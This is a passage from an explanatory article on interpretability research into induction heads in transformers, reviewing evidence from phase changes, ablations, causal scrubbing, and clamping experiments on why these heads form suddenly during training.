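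Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that one paragraph is an anecdote, and they also made a systematic comparison. They took the list of 10,000 token losses at the end of the phase change, subtracted the list from the start, and scaled the result to length one. Call this vector v. They then removed a single head h from the model and recorded how the same 10,000 losses changed, which gives a vector a_h. The dot product

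v · a_h

is negative if removing the head undoes what happened during the phase change. It was negative for induction heads, so the pattern in the Harry Potter paragraph also holds for ordinary training text. There was one odd exception in the attention-only model with six layers. A head that developed in the later half of training had a similar effect when removed, although it was not an induction head, and the researchers did not know what it was.

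### How much the coincidence proves

Olsson and colleagues argued, correctly, that two sharp changes were unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance. But the models were not independent trials, because they shared much of their training setup, and those with the same dataset were trained on the same texts in the same order. If induction heads and some unrelated ability each tended to appear after about 3 billion tokens, they would appear together in every model, and testing more models of the same kind would not show that they were unrelated.

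Later research makes this worry more concrete. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with various batch sizes (the number of texts per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per text), and added public models of up to 7 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which induction heads begin to form:

N ≈ 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the batch size and C is the context size. The window of 2.5–5 billion tokens is therefore not universal, and earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox had found induction heads forming after anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference, which explains why small and large models can change at the same time if they share a batch size and context size.

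The formula fits the original models less well in absolute terms. Their training figures imply about 128 texts of 8,192 tokens per step. At that batch size, the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed change. Part of the gap may arise because the formula predicts when the prefix-matching score first rises, not when the whole transition happens. The small models' learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was also rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed their transition.

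That rise overlaps with the start of the small models' phase change, but the team found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the jump. The team reduced weight decay, which keeps the weights small, at about 5 billion tokens, after the small models had changed. The small models trained only on books went through the same phase change, so it does not depend on one dataset.

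*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several types of attention head besides induction heads, including heads that copy names and heads that suppress copying, also emerge at similar token counts in models of different sizes. They don't necessarily form at the same time as induction heads. But since several components have consistent timing across model sizes, that consistency is only weak evidence that any one of them causes a given change.

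Olsson and colleagues considered a specific version of this problem, in which the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to use one layer's output in another. Induction heads need this ability, but so would many other mechanisms, and those might produce much of the improvement. Induction heads would then be one visible result of the change and not the main cause of the improvement.

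The timing evidence is also coarse for the largest models. Their snapshots come at about 2.15 billion tokens and then at 4.3 billion or later, so at most one falls within the window, and two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

### Giving a single layer what it lacks

A better test is to make induction easier and see whether the token-loss difference responds. Olsson and colleagues did this by putting the missing information about the previous token directly into the keys. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces its key k_j at position j with a blend of that key and the one before it:

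k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Training sets the number α separately for each head, and the function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 1, the head works in the ordinary way. If it is close to 0, the key at each position describes the previous token.

In the text A B C A, such a head can do induction without a previous-token head or a second layer. The key at position 2 now comes from A, so it matches the query from the last A. The change affects only the keys, so the value at position 2 still comes from B, and the head copies B.

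The researchers therefore predicted that if induction heads were the main cause of the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should also have the jump, and deeper models might have it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, unlike the ordinary one-layer model. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. In both models with smeared keys, the induction heads formed as the token-loss difference rose.

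This is stronger evidence than the original coincidence because the researchers deliberately changed when the heads formed, and the improvement shifted too. We wouldn't expect that if the timing had matched only by chance. The one-layer result also shows that the jump doesn't require a general ability to combine attention layers, which is another possible cause. The one-layer model had the jump even though it had no earlier attention layer to draw on.

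The modification doesn't isolate induction perfectly, because a smeared key gives a head information about two neighbouring tokens, which the head could also use for other things, such as recognising fixed word pairs from the training data. The paper also presents the experiment's results only for models with one and two layers. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large improvement in in-context learning, which leaves open what else a large model might use.

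### Removing heads one at a time

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations. In each one, the researchers set the output of one head to zero, ran the model on the 10,000 test texts, and recorded the change in the token-loss difference. They did this for every head in the small models, at snapshots throughout training.

There are two ways to ablate a head, and they measure different things. In a full ablation, all later layers recompute everything without the missing head, so removing the previous-token head, for example, makes the induction head attend to the wrong places. In a pattern-preserving ablation, every other head keeps its attention pattern from the intact model, as in the earlier test of V-composition, so the induction head still attends to the right token.

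The paper's main results use pattern-preserving ablations, which measure what a head contributes through the information it passes on, but not through its influence on where later heads attend. The results therefore attribute to the induction head an effect that also requires the previous-token head. This is reasonable for identifying which head finally raises the right logit, but it does not mean the previous-token head is unimportant.

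When the attention patterns in an attention-only model are held fixed, the logits are linear (layer normalisation aside), and removing a head subtracts the terms that contain it. The only term without a head depends on the current token alone, so everything the model gains from its context must come from the heads.

Induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in these models from the start of the phase change until the end of training. Together with the analysis of the weights, this makes a convincing case that induction heads are the main mechanism behind the falling loss in small attention-only models.

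More strangely, removing most of the *other* heads increased the difference, even though damaging a model should not make it better at learning from context. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to tokens that can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the context. If the damage affects general knowledge, the context has more left to contribute. The measure allows this because a model can get worse everywhere and still improve its score. If removing a head adds 0.2 nats to the loss at the 50th token and 0.1 at the 500th, the difference goes up by 0.1.

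In small models with MLP layers, the results looked broadly similar but were harder to interpret. An MLP layer may depend on the typical size of a head's output, so removing the head can disrupt neurons even if the head had no meaningful role. Conversely, an MLP layer may use two heads but work nearly as well with one, so removing either head alone makes it look unimportant. The results for individual models were also less tidy. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others, and in the four-layer model the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads.

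Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters N, and the compute for each run grows with N, so the compute needed to test every head grows as about N^1.33. Testing every head in a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 10,000 times as much compute as in one with 13 million.

Yin and Steinhardt later removed whole groups of heads from larger models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. In their smallest models, removing either kind had no significantly larger effect than removing randomly chosen heads. This seems to conflict with the original result, but the methods differ considerably. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs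 with averages instead of zeros, and they did not remove any induction head that also ranked among the top function-vector heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a standard model with 3 billion parameters and two variants that duplicate or reuse layers. In all three, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did. The harm from removing induction heads also grew with position in the text, as one would expect of heads that search the earlier text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off.

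In the standard model, however, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, even late in the text. The token-loss difference mostly doesn't reflect this, because harm that is about the same at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out in the subtraction. These later ablations therefore support the claim that induction heads contribute to the difference in large models, but they establish only that induction heads contribute more than function-vector heads, not that they account for most of it.

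### Strong evidence for small models, weaker for large ones

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for different sizes and types of model. The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for *most* of in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and token-loss difference rise together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
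| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablations | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Extrapolation from small models | Not needed | Not needed | Analogy |
| Strongest of all six arguments | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence as strong and causal in both groups of small models, and as medium in large ones. The table leaves out two further arguments, one based on the analysis of the weights and the other on induction heads in a large model, which can also translate or match abstract patterns.

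The grades seem fair for the small models. "Medium" is generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because at most one snapshot falls within the phase change and the team removed no heads from those models. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during the phase change. This shows only when the improvement came, though Olsson and colleagues noted that one might "naively" credit all of it to induction heads. They also thought their case was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, because other mechanisms might take over later without changing the total. Later work, notably by Yin and Steinhardt, disputes extending the claim to few-shot learning.

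The case for large models depends largely on whether one can extrapolate from smaller ones. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models of all sizes with more than one layer look alike on their measurements: they show the same abrupt rise in in-context learning, form induction heads, and change their predictions in similar ways during training. They asked at what size a different mechanism would take over, if one does, and why there is no sign of it.

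"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives a possible answer. Induction is only one way that heads can build on the output of earlier heads. A two-layer model with 24 heads has little room for other such combinations, but the 40-layer model has 1,600 heads. If all these combinations form during the phase change, the others could together contribute more than induction heads do in a large enough model. The measurements would still show induction heads forming as the token-loss difference rises. The one-layer model with smeared keys doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a small model can do without the other combinations.

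### The same difference at every size

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, and further training hardly changes it. The similarity across sizes is puzzling because larger models are better at nearly everything else, and one would expect them to gain more from context too.

The result doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of positions. When the researchers compared the loss at various earlier positions with the loss at the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, the models still differed only slightly. By some of these definitions, the small models gained a little more than the large ones.

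The models do differ at the start of the text. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens, perhaps because they have learned more about the world and can identify the kind of text from fewer clues. After that, the loss falls by roughly the same amount in every model. For example, a small model's loss might fall from 3.5 to 3.1 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens, and a large model's from 2.5 to 2.1. Both fall by 0.4, but the large model has already made the easy gains, so its improvement is probably harder to achieve. Olsson and colleagues said this made the result "strange" rather than "shocking", and they could not explain why the two effects should balance so exactly.

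The constant difference is consistent with one mechanism doing the same job in every model, but equally consistent with large models using additional mechanisms to gain the same 0.4 nats from harder text. It also weakens the argument from similarity, because a measurement that barely distinguishes a two-layer model from one with 13 billion parameters is unlikely to reveal a change of mechanism between them.

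The difference also doesn't always stay constant. In Kapl and colleagues' models, which have 360 million to 3 billion parameters, it declined as training went on because predictions early in the text improved more than later ones. The models got better at few-shot tasks over the same period.

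## Replacing the circuit with its description

Elhage and colleagues derived the two-head circuit from a model's weights, and later ablations showed that induction heads matter for prediction. Neither result shows how much of what an induction head does the two-head account explains. A stricter test replaces part of the real computation with the idealised description and measures how well the model still predicts. If the description leaves out nothing important, the loss should stay the same. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran two tests of this kind on two-layer attention-only models in 2022.

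### Giving the heads an ideal attention pattern

Adam Scherlis of Redwood reported the first test in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. Scherlis's team replaced a head's attention scores with the pattern expected under the two-head account and left the rest of the model unchanged. They compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from ablating the head. The loss recovered is the share of the rise from ablation that the replacement avoids.

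For the previous-token head, a pattern that attends only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss. For the induction head, the team used a pattern that attends only to the first token of the text and to tokens that immediately followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which recovered about 65%. Their induction heads also matched pairs of tokens, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C]. Including these matches recovered a further 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution missing.

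The weights also matched the account. K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's W_QK matrix. The previous-token head copies a token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's matrix translates it back into the usual embedding.

The experiment tested which tokens the heads attend to, but not how they compute that attention pattern. An induction head that used pointer arithmetic would attend to the same tokens, so the ideal pattern would match it equally well. The heads also kept their own values and output matrices, so the 65% figure doesn't test the copying step.

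### Mixing in a second text

Later in 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research tested the connections between the heads in *Causal Scrubbing*. Their method starts from the idea that an explanation of a network implies which activations can be swapped without changing the network's behaviour. If a component supposedly detects only whether a number is greater than 3, replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should not change the behaviour. If a component supposedly doesn't matter, its activation should be replaceable with one from any other input. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the explanation permits at once and checks whether the model still performs well.

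The model had two layers of eight heads and, like Elhage and colleagues' models, kept the position signal out of the values and the residual stream. The team identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first by looking at attention patterns. They used text from web pages and scored only predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction after them tends to beat plain word-pair statistics. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each case, so a head also had to avoid copying when copying would make the prediction worse.

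The test has four steps:

1. Pair each text X with an unrelated text Y. Run the intact model on X. The average loss was 0.160.
2. Run the model on X again, but replace the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on Y. The loss rose to 0.213.
3. Restore the induction heads, but give them information from X only along the routes that the explanation calls important. Use activations from Y on every other route. Call the resulting loss L.
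4. Calculate the loss recovered:

R = (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

R is 100% if the restricted heads are as useful as the real ones and 0% if they are no better than scrambled ones. It can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true percentage.

The researchers replaced the unwanted activations with activations from another text, rather than setting them to zero or to their average as most earlier work did. They wanted to test the claim that a route carries no relevant information, which is different from the claim that the model would work without it. Zeroing an output can do damage just because later layers depend on its usual size. An activation from another text has a normal size and varies normally, but has no connection to the right answer.

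### The simple account recovers 35%

The two-head account includes a separate claim about each of an induction head's three inputs. Let e_j be the embedding at position j and a_j the combined output of the first-layer heads there. The induction heads normally receive e_j + a_j from that position.

The account implies that the values depend only on the embeddings. To test this, the researchers computed the values from e_j(X) + a_j(Y), where e_j(X) is the embedding from the real text and a_j(Y) is everything else, taken from the other text. This recovered 90% of the loss. The same replacement for the queries, which should also depend only on the embeddings, recovered 51%.

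The keys should depend only on what the previous-token head copies from position j − 1. The researchers therefore kept that contribution from X and took everything else from Y, including e_j. They also took the previous-token head's attention weights from Y, since an ideal previous-token head would have the same weights on any text. This recovered 79%.

With all three restrictions together, the heads recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. This joint score is nearly the product of the three separate scores (0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 = 0.36), and it also stayed within two percentage points of the product in every later version of the explanation. Each inaccuracy seems to remove a fairly constant share of the remaining benefit, so several moderate inaccuracies can produce a very low total.

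The queries did worst, even though an induction head's query only has to describe the current token. This is probably because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and write a transformed copy of it into the residual stream. The induction heads have learned to read the embedding and these copies together. When the researchers replaced the copies with copies from Y, the query became a blend of two different tokens. So a score of 51% doesn't show that half of the query describes something other than the current token.

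### Adding the missing routes

Chan and colleagues then relaxed the explanation in stages.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
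| Three of those heads treated as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first change let every first-layer head add what it copies from the current token to the queries and values, and what it copies from the previous token to the keys. The attention weights still came from Y, so the heads could not adapt them to the text. The change raised the joint score from 35% to 62%.

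Next, the researchers let the queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it. An induction head could then respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as Scherlis had found, and the score rose to 76%. Three tokens was the smallest window that captured nearly all the effect. The result fits the published correction to the 2021 diagram, in which some induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

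The remaining problem was that some first-layer heads do not have a typical attention pattern. Three of them often attended to every copy of the current token. At the last " Democratic" in one article, for example, such a head attended to that token and all its earlier occurrences. Attention weights borrowed from Y would fall on positions where X has different words. When the researchers let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally on X for the queries and keys, the score reached 91%.

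The explanation that achieved this gain no longer specified what the four heads do, so they could pass on anything from the text. An explanation that allows all information through on every route would automatically recover 100% and explain nothing, so a higher score is better only if the explanation still rules out some possibilities.

The 86% version specifies what the three first-layer heads contribute, though it scored five points lower than the version with unrestricted heads. A first-layer head reads only token embeddings, so attending to five earlier copies of " Democratic" produces the same output as attending to the current one. The researchers split each head's output into two parts: what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, and the remainder. For the queries, they kept the first part from X and took the remainder from Y. For the keys, they reused the restrictions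 from the 76% version.

One further adjustment raised the figure by three points, to 89%. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the token "ve" attends past the apostrophe to "I", and the head also behaves unusually around "a", "an", "to" and full stops. The researchers listed such cases and borrowed attention weights only from positions that were equally typical or atypical. They described the list as crude and easy to improve. Adding these exceptions also makes the explanation longer and harder to state in one sentence.

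### Why 65% and 35% don't conflict

The simple account looks almost twice as good in Scherlis's test as in Chan and colleagues' test, but the two tests concern different claims. Scherlis gave the induction head the attention pattern it ought to have, whereas Chan and colleagues made the head compute its own pattern from restricted information. A head could attend exactly as the induction rule requires, yet have a query that relies heavily on copies of the current token from other first-layer heads. It would score perfectly on Scherlis's test, but scrubbing those copies would spoil the query and make the head attend to the wrong tokens.

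The previous-token head shows the same difference. The 99% score means that it attends where it should, but the 79% score for the keys means that the induction heads use more than this head's ordinary output. The experiments also used different models and baselines. Scherlis ablated one head at a time, while Chan and colleagues scrambled two induction heads and scored only selected tokens. They recovered less of the loss when they scored all tokens.

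The causal scrubbing tests were less demanding in one respect, because their explanations specified which tokens' information may reach an induction head but not what the head does with it. A head that used the same three tokens for something other than matching could also have scored 86%. Scherlis's ideal pattern did specify the rule, and with two-token matches it recovered about 75%. The two scores support different parts of the account, so 86% is not an improvement on 75%.

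### Is the simple account wrong or just incomplete?

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote in a later review of Redwood Research's work that the results showed induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people claimed. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after the project, partly because of such results.

Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argued about this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue. One of the sceptics denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that are well explained as doing induction. The sceptics guessed that replacing induction heads with a program for strict induction would recover only 10–20% of the loss. Scherlis's 65% suggests that this guess is too low for small models, although Scherlis's version kept the head's real copying step. One participant expected the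 induction account to do much better in small attention-only models than in large ones.

Nanda replied that the 2021 derivation had shown that one term in the heads' computation performs induction, but not that the heads do nothing else. Nanda expected many variants of induction, including longer matches and special handling of split words. But some heads behave very much like induction heads while others seem irrelevant to the task, and a network with no comprehensible structure would not show that difference.

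Part of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's switch from a mechanistic definition to a behavioural one. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that people who cite the papers do not always acknowledge the difference. Readers can then mistake evidence that a head continues repeated random text for evidence that it does so through the two-head circuit.

The researchers who proposed the account do not seem to have thought it was complete. When Chan and colleagues described the 35% experiment to some of Olsson's co-authors and asked them to predict the score, the co-authors guessed roughly right.

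The refinements also suggest that the account identifies the main path and leaves out supporting ones, since no refinement gave the induction heads an unrelated job. The score rose by 51 points between the 35% and 86% versions. About 37 points came from letting information about the current or previous token arrive through additional first-layer heads, and the other 14 came from letting the heads use a wider window of tokens. The split might have been different if the researchers had made the changes in another order.

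In this model, the induction rule held up better than the claim that the circuit consists of two heads. The wider window requires a change to the rule, and it is not limited to toy models. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B also use the tokens before an earlier match. The amended rule is still short, but the wiring is harder to summarise because it involves most of the first layer.

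### What a percentage of loss can tell us

These conclusions depend on whether loss recovered is a sensible measure, which is disputed. A few months after publication, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

The score depends on the baseline. If scrambling the heads had done twice as much damage, a final loss of 0.194 would have meant a recovery of about 68% instead of 35%. The team also applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, and their full explanation recovered 72%. The baseline for that score was the loss after shuffling the correct answers, so we can't conclude that the team understood the bracket circuit twice as well as the induction circuit.

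A false explanation can also score well. For instance, a model may have one component that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the rule when it would be harmful. On texts where the rule works, the suppressing component only hurts performance. An explanation that ignores this component can look complete because the performance gained by leaving it out offsets the performance lost to other gaps.

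Redwood Research constructed an extreme example. A network has to guess a bit that it cannot work out. In easy rounds it earns 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it earns 10 or loses 20, and "I don't know" always scores zero. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average if the two kinds are equally common. Suppose someone claims that the network can work out the correct answer in hard rounds. This explanation treats a hard round in which the answer is 1 as interchangeable with an easy round in which the network guesses 1. Making those swaps puts correct answers into the hard rounds, and the average rises about tenfold, to 2.6 points, even though the explanation is false.

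A restricted model might also have the same average loss as the original while making quite different predictions on individual texts. One reader therefore suggested comparing the two models' outputs directly. The researchers had preferred the average because matching every prediction would require them to explain the model's random errors too. This choice is reasonable for studying why the model does well, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the explanation describes the model's actual computation.

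The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue thought even high scores could be misleading. On a scale from a model whose components output only their averages up to GPT-4, GPT-2 Small, a weak early model, is already most of the way to the top. An explanation could therefore recover most of the loss while covering only abilities that weak models also have. One participant roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. Nanda found this argument compelling but suspected that the important differences between the models lie in a few crucial predictions rather than a slight improvement everywhere.

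Nanda also argued that the test itself might cause some of the missing performance, because any replacement puts the model in a somewhat unnatural state. It can change the scale used in layer normalisation, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. The sceptics answered that the loss might rise because the explanation is wrong. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later gave Nanda's concern some support, finding that layer normalisation alone accounts for perhaps 30% of models' compensation for a missing head's direct effect. But compensation can also shrink the damage in the baseline, so these effects make a score harder to interpret in either direction and don't justify adding a few points to every result.

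One early reader liked causal scrubbing but worried that it set the bar too high for calling something a circuit. In a comment on the 2023 dialogue, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the trade-off: explanations that involve only a small part of the network don't recover 99% of the loss, even for a single piece of behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats an interpretation as a faithful simplification of a network, so an explanation may omit details, and a replacement test helps show whether those details matter.

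Researchers still have not agreed on a replacement for these scores. In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues used a related method to refine the explanation of induction heads again, and noted the lack of agreement on how to evaluate such claims. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes formal statistical tests instead of ad hoc scores. It reports that two published circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximate the full model, so a circuit can include unnecessary parts as well as omit important ones.

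Shlegeris came to think that researchers should judge work on a model's internals by whether it improves performance on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from full reverse-engineering to tasks with measurable results. Practical tasks are a good test of whether an explanation is useful, but a weaker test of whether the two-head account is complete, because a particular task may require only an explanation of the main path.

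## Why induction heads appear suddenly in training

In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads formed within a short stretch of training, even though gradient descent moves each weight only slightly at each step, in the direction that lowers the loss. This suddenness might be one reason researchers understood induction heads so well.

Experiments on small models suggest that induction heads appear suddenly because they need several parts, and improving one part barely lowers the loss while the others are missing.

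### A model small enough to retrain many times

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of five tokens: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a final image that repeats one of the first two. The model has to give the label that followed the earlier copy. If letters stand for images and digits for labels, the right answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0. The images are handwritten characters from the public Omniglot dataset. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character didn't help the model.

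The standard version had 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. A training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the team could repeat it with many variations.

Early in training, accuracy rose to about 50% and stayed there. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but it couldn't tell which was correct and gave each about equal probability. Then the loss dropped almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also did well on characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training, so it had not simply memorised the training sequences. As the loss dropped, heads in the second layer began to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one.

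### Fixing one part while the others learn

Snapshots from training show when a component improves, but not whether its slow progress was holding back the rest of the model. To test this, Singh and colleagues fixed chosen activations at ideal values throughout training and let everything else learn. They call this clamping. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular neurons in a living brain.

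To fix the matching step, for example, they forced a second-layer head to put all its attention on the correct label. To fix the final copying step, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's logits for those labels. They focused these experiments on the circuit around a single induction head, Head 3 of the second layer. They concluded that this head forms suddenly because three subcircuits interact: previous-token copying in the first layer, query–key matching in the induction head, and output copying, which turns the label the head attends to into a prediction.

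| Fixed throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | Long plateau, then a drop |
| Only where a previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| Previous-token copying | Matching, output copying | Plateau, then a drop about 40% as long |
| Output copying | Previous-token copying, matching | Short plateau, then a drop about 25% as long |
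| Previous-token and output copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Output copying | Smooth exponential fall |

The loss fell smoothly from the start when the model had only matching or only output copying left to learn, but the plateau returned when it had two subcircuits to learn. The importance of output copying was surprising because earlier work had concentrated on how the head finds the right token and often treated copying it as easy. The evidence for the role of previous-token copying is less direct, since none of the experiments left the model with only that subcircuit to learn.

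The subcircuits also explain why some versions of the task take longer to learn. Adding characters or labels delayed the jump. More characters made only matching harder to learn, while more labels made only output copying harder. When the team fixed only previous-token copying and watched the other two subcircuits together, the two changes seemed to cause the same delay.

The team also tried fixing weights instead of activations, by giving new models a fully trained first layer and training only the second. The second layer learned much faster if the first came from a run with the same random starting weights as the new model. Models from different runs write the previous token into different directions of the residual stream, and the induction head has to learn which direction to read. A circuit with a simple description can therefore have different weights each time it forms.

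### The mathematics of the plateau

Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy model in which three vectors have to multiply together to give a target. Replacing the vectors with single numbers is a further simplification, but it lets us calculate the plateau by hand. Start with two parts whose strengths are a and b. Suppose that the circuit works only as well as their product, and that the ideal product is 1:

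L = ½(1 − ab)²

If training takes very small steps, each strength changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The rate at which a improves is proportional to b, and the reverse. When both are close to zero, neither gives the other much reason to grow. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product s = ab follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

This is the equation of an S-shaped curve. If both strengths start at 0.01, their product s starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half at t = ½ ln 9,999, or about 4.6. At half that time, s is still only about 0.01, and the loss has fallen by about 2%. But s rises from 10% to 90% in only ln 9, or about 2.2, units of time. On a graph, the curve looks flat for a while and then rises steeply, although the same equation holds throughout.

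Now fix b at 1, as clamping does. The equation for a becomes

da/dt = 1 − a

The loss falls fastest at the very beginning, and a reaches one half at t ≈ 0.7. There is no plateau.

With a third part c, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and if all three are equal,

da/dt = a²(1 − a³)

With two parts, a small a grows at a rate of about a, which is exponential growth. With three, it grows at a rate of about a², which is a hundred times slower when a is 0.01. If all three strengths start at 0.01, their product reaches one half at t ≈ 99, compared with 4.6 for two parts. Part of this difference is due to the product starting smaller, but even if it starts at 0.0001, as it did with two parts, the wait is about 21. The third part lengthens the wait without slowing the jump, since the rise from 10% to 90% still takes only about 2.0.

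Singh and colleagues attribute the longer wait to the shape of the loss around zero. Zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. If every part moves a small distance ε from zero, the loss changes in proportion to ε² with two parts and ε³ with three. The loss is therefore flatter near zero with three parts, so gradient descent takes longer to move away.

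A pure product exaggerates the difficulty of starting from zero. If all its strengths started at exactly zero, they would have no slope to follow and would never change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) started a simplified two-layer model with every weight at zero, and it still formed an induction head. They proved that on a task made of item-label pairs, training can move such a model along only 19 directions, however many weights it has. In their experiments, only three of these directions mattered at the end. Those three correspond closely to the subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found, and an induction head formed slightly faster without the other 16.

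The model can leave zero because even untrained attention is slightly useful. A head that attends equally to everything averages the whole context, which includes a little of the correct label. Output copying therefore helps slightly from the start and develops first, in a time proportional to N. Matching develops next. Each label comes right after its item, so even an untrained first layer gives the label a faint trace of that item, which the second layer can match. The previous-token part develops last, when the other two already work and the signal for improving it is strong. Under stricter assumptions, including that only these three quantities can change, Muşat and colleagues proved this order and showed that the total wait grows with N², so twice as many pairs would take about four times as long.

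### Several heads do the same job

The account so far describes a single induction head, but several formed in Singh and colleagues' full model. The researchers tested each head's importance in two ways, first by removing one second-layer head at a time. Removing the strongest, Head 3, reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. On its own, this test might suggest that no single head did much.

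They then removed every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, and some of the others also did well alone. Without Head 3, the other heads together reached about the same accuracy. Removing a head shows whether the model needs it, but not whether that head can do the task by itself.

The extra heads seem to speed up learning, although the task doesn't require them. With only one second-layer head active throughout training, the model still learned the task regardless of which head it was, but the jump came later. With Head 3 and any one other head active, the loss curve was close to the full model's.

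The first layer also had three heads doing the same job, attending to the previous token. Their connections to the induction heads were many-to-many. For example, Head 3 could use any of the three, and one of the three could support at least three induction heads. Again, the team could see most of these routes only by leaving one head active in each layer. The strongest pair reached 90% accuracy by itself when the second-layer heads kept their normal values. Measures of composition calculated from the weights, like those in Elhage and colleagues' original study, showed the main connections but were much noisier.

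The other five first-layer heads mattered too. Accuracy fell to 34% when the team removed them but kept the second layer's attention patterns unchanged, and stayed above 99% when the team kept the second layer's values unchanged instead. These five heads therefore affect what the induction heads copy more than where the induction heads attend. This effect, called V-composition, made little difference in the original two-layer model.

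As in Elhage and colleagues' model, the circuit had more than two heads, but researchers could still state the rule in one sentence. It seems to have helped that the additional heads mostly repeat a few roles, so a researcher can understand the roles without following every route. However, redundancy makes the roles harder to find by ablation, and heads in larger models also compensate for one another.

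### Simpler strategies can help or get in the way

During the 50% plateau, Singh and colleagues' model used a simple strategy of choosing one of the labels in the sequence. Such a strategy seems to help the induction head form on some tasks but not on others.

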